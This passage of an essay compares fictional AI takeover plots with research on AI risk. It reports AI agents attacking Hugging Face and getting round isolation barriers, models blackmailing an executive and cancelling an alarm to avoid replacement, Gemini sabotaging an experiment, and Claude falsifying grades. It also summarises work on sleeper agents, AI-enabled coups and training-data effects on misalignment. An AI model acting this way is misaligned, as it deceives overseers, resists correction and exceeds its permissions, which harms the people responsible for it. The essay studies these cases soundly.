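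This is very unlike V.I.K.I. and its robots. No central machine gave the orders, as far as METR's account shows, and about 500 agents did not take part. In the fiction that Osawa and colleagues scored, even "infrastructure" systems such as Skynet rarely consisted of many units acting together. But the contrast may be smaller than it looks, because copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so several hundred of them could reach the same bad idea without much debate.

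The agents' goal was also unlike anything in *Person of Interest*. They attacked a real company for the sake of a test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's grading program worked, and less to steal the answers.

One part of the incident resembles the covert plot. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then moved to contain them. The off switch at the end of the fictional plot is not entirely unrealistic while a company still runs the computers that its agents depend on.

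### Hostile, indifferent or sure that it is right

The agents were probably indifferent to Hugging Face rather than hostile. People who study AI risk have long argued that such indifference is the more likely danger. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a self-funded report for policymakers, claims that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligent AI reject the malevolent robots of *The Terminator*.

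Eden argues that malice is a human trait and sees no reason why it should appear in a machine, but that a machine can do terrible harm without it. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they hate pigs, and road builders don't hate the ants whose nest they destroy. Eden also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Even a well-meaning system could be dangerous if it didn't understand that people value their freedom and decided that they would be happiest on drugs, which is nearly the plot of *This Perfect Day*.

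The argument is convincing about Skynet but weaker against stories of covert takeover, whose machines are seldom malicious. Asimov's Machines want to protect humanity, V.I.K.I. thinks it is protecting humanity, and Eden considers HAL one of the more rational AIs in film. Samaritan treats a pollster as an obstacle, without malice.

Eden's first step also looks weaker than it did in 2016. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they could pick up human motives from it rather than develop them spontaneously. In Anthropic's lethal scenario, the reason given in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for canceling the alarm was the model's own continued operation. That doesn't read like indifference to being replaced, though researchers don't know how faithfully such reasoning reflects what a model is doing.

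The 2026 simulations suggest that AI systems could also deceive people out of moral conviction, rather than hostility or indifference. Gemini sabotaged an experiment that it had objected to on another model's behalf, and Claude gave false grades to protect refusals that it considered right. Calvin attributes similar reasoning to the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", so on this point the 1950 story was more accurate than accounts that consider only hostility and indifference. A system with good values might well be less dangerous than one with bad values, but it would still be a problem if it lied to the people in charge whenever it felt sure that they were wrong.

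### When people want the power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Unlike a covert takeover story, this danger doesn't require a machine with an aim of its own.

Nobody can carry out a coup alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to shoot and officials to keep the government running, and these people sometimes refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would no longer need their consent. A head of government might insist that military AI systems obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

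The third route is closest to the fictional plot. Someone who helps to build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to himself. If governments and armies then adopted the system, it could secretly work for him inside all of them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that something similar is possible on a small scale. The researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Hiding a loyalty to one man in a system that has to make thousands of complicated decisions would be much harder, and there is no public evidence that anybody has done it.

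Heinlein's Prof and Levin's Wei are fictional people who hide behind a computer. Davidson and colleagues want to limit what people can do with AI. They propose that AI companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for coups, check systems for secret loyalties and make sure that no single person controls the most powerful ones. These measures would also hinder a machine like Samaritan, which relies on Greer and his operatives.

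### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize power and no person used one to do so.

Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, a state could raise its money from the owners of AI systems and would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Some oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, are a rough precedent. Each decision to replace a person with a machine could be sensible, since whoever refused would fall behind competitors. The effects could also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer depended on workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and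 AI-written news and entertainment might persuade people that this was normal.

This would be a loss of control, but it might never become a takeover. "The Machine Stops" and *WALL-E* come much closer to it than "Prophets" does, although the plot of *WALL-E* still has the ship's autopilot, Auto, steal a plant. None of the safeguards in this comparison would prevent it. Elections could continue with paper ballots, audits that use dice to select ballots, and accurate totals, while the winners had less and less reason to care what voters wanted.

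The argument is less certain than the math behind election audits. It assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, and that voters won't use their remaining power in time to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate voters, who have often won rights and benefits that governments had no economic need to give them. But those voters could usually strike or refuse to fight, and it isn't clear how much they would have won without those threats.

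## What harm do critics say the stories do, and does the evidence bear them out?

Takeover stories tend to feature scheming machines, since a gradual loss of control, with no secret to hide, would make a dull film. Some critics think this leads people to worry about a machine that doesn't exist and neglect the harm AI is already doing. Others complain that the stories make serious warnings sound silly. More recently, AI researchers have started to test whether language models learn to misbehave from what people write about AI, including these stories.

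### Strong and weak stories about AI

Researchers have long distinguished "strong" AI, which would match the human mind, from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks such as translation or chess. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) applies this distinction to how people talk about AI. Strong AI narratives describe machines with human or superhuman faculties, while weak AI narratives describe the more limited systems that people already have.

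Both weak and strong narratives can be fiction or nonfiction. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is a weak narrative because it is about a voice assistant. In the same year Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. This was a strong narrative, though he meant it as fact. Google denied the claim and fired him, but the press was soon debating whether LaMDA had feelings.

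Bory and colleagues think strong narratives get far too much attention. They fear that the concrete risks of existing systems "might fade into the background of political attention and action". One of their examples is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Bory and colleagues concede that such concerns may have some basis, but object that such talk can leave out discrimination, faked images and artists' copyright.

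The distinction between weak and strong narratives was easier to draw in 2024 than it is now. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were real, so a report about them counts as a weak narrative, but it reads very much like a strong one.

Covert takeover stories are hard to classify too. Samaritan in "Prophets" is as strong as an AI can be, but it works by blocking phone calls, watching through security cameras and interfering with an election, all of which people could do without AI. A viewer left worried about vote-counting software would be worried about a present problem, so these may be among the takeover stories that distract least from present problems.

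The best evidence Bory and colleagues offer comes from government documents, and it seems to count against their fear. They found that officials tend to use grand language when they introduce a policy on AI and much plainer language in the rules. A draft report for a committee of the European Parliament suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element, after air, earth, water and fire. Lawmakers evidently still regulated ordinary systems, since the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set rules for AI in education, border control and access to public services. The grand language might have weakened those rules, but the study can't show whether it did, because Bory and colleagues proposed a way of sorting narratives and didn't measure their effects.

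Vicsek and Pinter cite Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, for the complaint that stories about an AI with a mind of its own distract from present risks. Hermann is more cautious in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024). She observes that warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk echo films about Skynet, and says it is still debated whether these warnings are more than marketing and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions.

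Hermann argues, more interestingly, that fictional AI often stands for something else. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* has human rulers, but the 2020 television version replaces them with an AI system called Indra. She expects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a bank clerk never learns what he is accused of, would turn the court into an inscrutable computer. In both cases, the audience is frightened by power that nobody can question, which people feared long before they had computers.

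If she is right about the metaphor, the distraction charge is somewhat weaker, because someone who sees Samaritan as a picture of secret government surveillance is already thinking about the present. The charge then applies mainly to people who take the machine literally. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* likewise reads films about robot household slaves as stories about how people treat other people, and calls an inadequate "import" of fiction into reality useless. Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) argues that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world, and traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence back to fiction.

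But a story can be a metaphor and still be about its literal subject. "Prophets" is partly about unaccountable power, and it is also about computers that count votes, which most American counties use.

### Can people worry about two things?

The debate over whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present risks is mostly about serious warnings, and films play a minor part in it. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords took a milder view. The House said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but its committee also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

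An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark says the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to worry about extinction. One reason it gives is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm their products do now.

That is a reasonable suspicion, but it takes several more steps to conclude that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step. One version of the argument is that such talk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the boom. ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, people wouldn't necessarily stop caring about discrimination.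 The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

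In each experiment, one group saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short text under it. Another group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

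The headlines about extinction had an effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines would lower people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
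|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look statistically significant by luck alone. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 in the first row was significant, and it is evidence against the critics' claim.

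The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. It didn't reappear in June. The published figures imply a margin of error for the June result of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. People thought immediate harms more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

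The simple version of the distraction argument, that worrying about AI takeover makes people worry less about other harms, is probably wrong, at least for headlines. Nobody has tested a film such as *Eagle Eye*, which might have a different effect. The critics' argument is also weakest when applied to individuals, because a person can take on a second worry without giving up the first, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings can't add an eleventh. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

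To settle that, someone would have to compare how much time and money legislatures and funders gave each problem before and after the warnings became prominent. They would also have to allow for ChatGPT, which made people talk more about all aspects of AI.

The two concerns may not compete for the same money. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can make catastrophes more likely or worse, so reducing those harms would help with both. For example, a county that keeps paper ballots and audits them protects itself against human cheats today, and the same measures would protect it against a machine like Samaritan at no extra cost.

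### "Sci-fi doom"

When Hoes announced these results online, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called her phrase "totally inappropriate". People who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously often hear such phrases. Films have told the story so many times that a listener can dismiss a warning about it just by naming a film.

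Undark does something like this when it says that the risk is low for all such scenarios, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket". But it also gives a proper reason, which doesn't depend on the mention of Skynet. It argues that there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. That argument now looks rather weaker, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack got round the barriers meant to isolate them, though they showed no clear sign of hostility.

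*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many such arguments, including the claim that "sci-fi-like horrors" have no clear path from current tools. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety research takes a long time, so people who wait until they can see the path may start too late. This is a good answer to someone who says "not yet", but it doesn't show that the path exists. They also usefully distinguish deniers, who ignore the danger, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt how large it is. They then sort the doubts by the kind of mistake each involves, which is rather unfair to sceptics whose doubts are correct.

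Experts don't agree on which misunderstanding is worse. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the biggest risk is that people rule out a catastrophe as impossible. Another thought the pressing problem was "evil corporations" rather than "evil AI". These are selected answers, so they don't show how many experts hold either view.

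Critics do compare warnings to films, but there is very little evidence that the comparison persuades people to dismiss the warnings. Most of the relevant evidence points the other way. In Young and Carpenter's survey, science fiction fans who had just been reminded of killer robot films were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised concern about extinction even though the plot was familiar. Most of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed thought milder versions of fictional problems could be real.

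None of these studies tested a warning about AI takeover with and without a mention of a film, so the claim that films have discredited such warnings remains plausible but largely unproven.

### What a resemblance is worth

The comparison with films would be a bad argument even if it persuaded nobody. A fact is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Writers would invent computers that steal elections whether or not a computer will ever steal one, because the idea is frightening and makes a good plot.

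Suppose there are 1,000 claims about the future, of which 100 are true, and that writers have made films about 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. Then 95 true claims and 855 false claims have films. Of those 950 claims, 10% are true, the same share as among all 1,000, so in this example learning that a claim resembles a film doesn't change how likely it is to be true.

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) features atomic bombs, three decades before anyone built one. He also wrote about invading Martians and an invisible man. Someone who dismissed physicists' warnings about a bomb in 1939 because they sounded like Wells would have been badly wrong, but it would also have been wrong to prepare for Martians because he wrote about them.

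A resemblance can still matter indirectly. If someone believes a claim only because of a film, pointing this out removes their reason for believing it, but the claim is no less likely than it was before they saw the film. The same limit applies to Heffernan's history. If the idea that AI threatens human existence began in fiction, anyone who holds it needs reasons from elsewhere, and Nick Bostrom and others have offered some.

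People also repeat exciting claims more than dull ones, so a warning that would make a good film may have spread widely without anyone checking it. That is a good reason to find out where the warning came from, but its resemblance to a film is no longer relevant once someone has examined the evidence for it.

### The machines' reading list

People can remind themselves that a film is fiction, but a language model learns from text that includes many stories about AI. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection taken largely from the internet. If someone then tells it "You are an AI assistant", it produces what such a character would probably do, based on that collection. If most of the AIs in the collection lie and seize power, the model might do the same.

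*Misalignment* means that an AI system acts on aims or dispositions its developers did not intend. When writing about misaligned AI helps to cause it, researchers call it *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe their study as the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The models differed in what their training text said about AI:

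- The default model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with unfriendly mentions of characters such as HAL 9000. Their filter flagged about 9% of the text.
- A third model had the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth had the ordinary text plus a similar quantity of invented documents about AIs that behave well.

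Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios that Anthropic's Claude had written from real texts about AI safety. Each scenario had one good and one bad course of action. One comes from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The model has to choose between making the successor faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model but seemingly faithful when inspectors examine it.

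The invented documents covered the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, blog posts and similar sources. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
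| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence for the critics. Removing writing about AI from its training data reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so something in that writing was apparently making the model's choices worse.

The effect of adding bad examples is much weaker. It raised the rate by six points on the first set and not at all on the second. Each scenario has only two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%, and a score of 51% doesn't suggest a strong tendency to misbehave. Each version was also trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The six-point rise took about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of added documents in the main part of pretraining. That is as much text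 as roughly 38,000 novels, all about AIs misbehaving in situations like those in the test. All the covert takeover stories ever written would amount to a small fraction of that.

The effect reversed after further training. Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When Tice and colleagues did this with all four models, the one that had learned from bad examples made fewer bad choices than the default model. They suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the increase in bad choices lasted through the later training, so the timing matters, though nobody quite knows why.

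Good examples had a larger and more durable effect. After the further training, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the default model. Its scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four points on average. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it, so they include the harmful plan as well as the refusal. "Prophets" has one good AI and one bad one. The results may reassure writers, because they suggest that AI companies would do better to add good examples than to try to remove every bad one.

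The tests are also very different from a covert takeover. Choosing between two written options takes no skill, and the models were too weak for anything more realistic. A small model that picks the treacherous answer 45% of the time may be unable to carry it out.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, its Claude models and many others blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how the company tried to find the cause and fix it.

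The researchers started with three possible explanations for Claude's blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. Claude might have picked it up from other training, such as training to improve its abilities. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

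Kutasov and colleagues now think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat. It didn't cover Claude working by itself, as it did in the blackmail test. As part of their evidence, they gave a smaller model further training aimed at harmlessness, and its behaviour kept improving. They count this against both of the other explanations, though it is weaker evidence against the second because the extra training didn't include the kind that improves a model's abilities.

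Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but this is a guess they didn't test. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That suggests the safety training had become attached to the name, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

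Next they tried using stories as a remedy. They had a language model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Then they trained a model on about 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. The stories were not about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. In a larger experiment, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

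Many of the later stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator describes how the AI character thinks, sets limits and stays calm. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories work, and say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

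This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that fiction had made it worse. A method without stories also worked very well. Anthropic trained Claude on chats in which a user faces a moral dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats improved its behaviour as much as roughly 85 million tokens of practice on dilemmas like those in the test. By contrast, training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up chances to misbehave only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to matter more than whether the explanation comes in a story.

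Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels to include a friendly AI, for example by giving Huck a loyal artificial companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories worked much less well than documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. Much of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and Huck's companion doesn't have to decide whether to deceive its developers. The documents also resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage. This result is compatible with Anthropic's if stories help by showing closely how an AI makes a decision, since Anthropic's stories did that and the rewritten classics mostly didn't.

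Neither work separates the influence of existing science fiction from that of other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues filtered out fiction about HAL along with news reports and research papers on deceptive AI, and Anthropic added new stories without removing the old ones. The main cause of bad behavior could be the safety literature, which describes treacherous AI in much more detail than any film does. A direct test would train two models on the same text, except that one model's copy would leave out fiction about AI, and compare their behavior.
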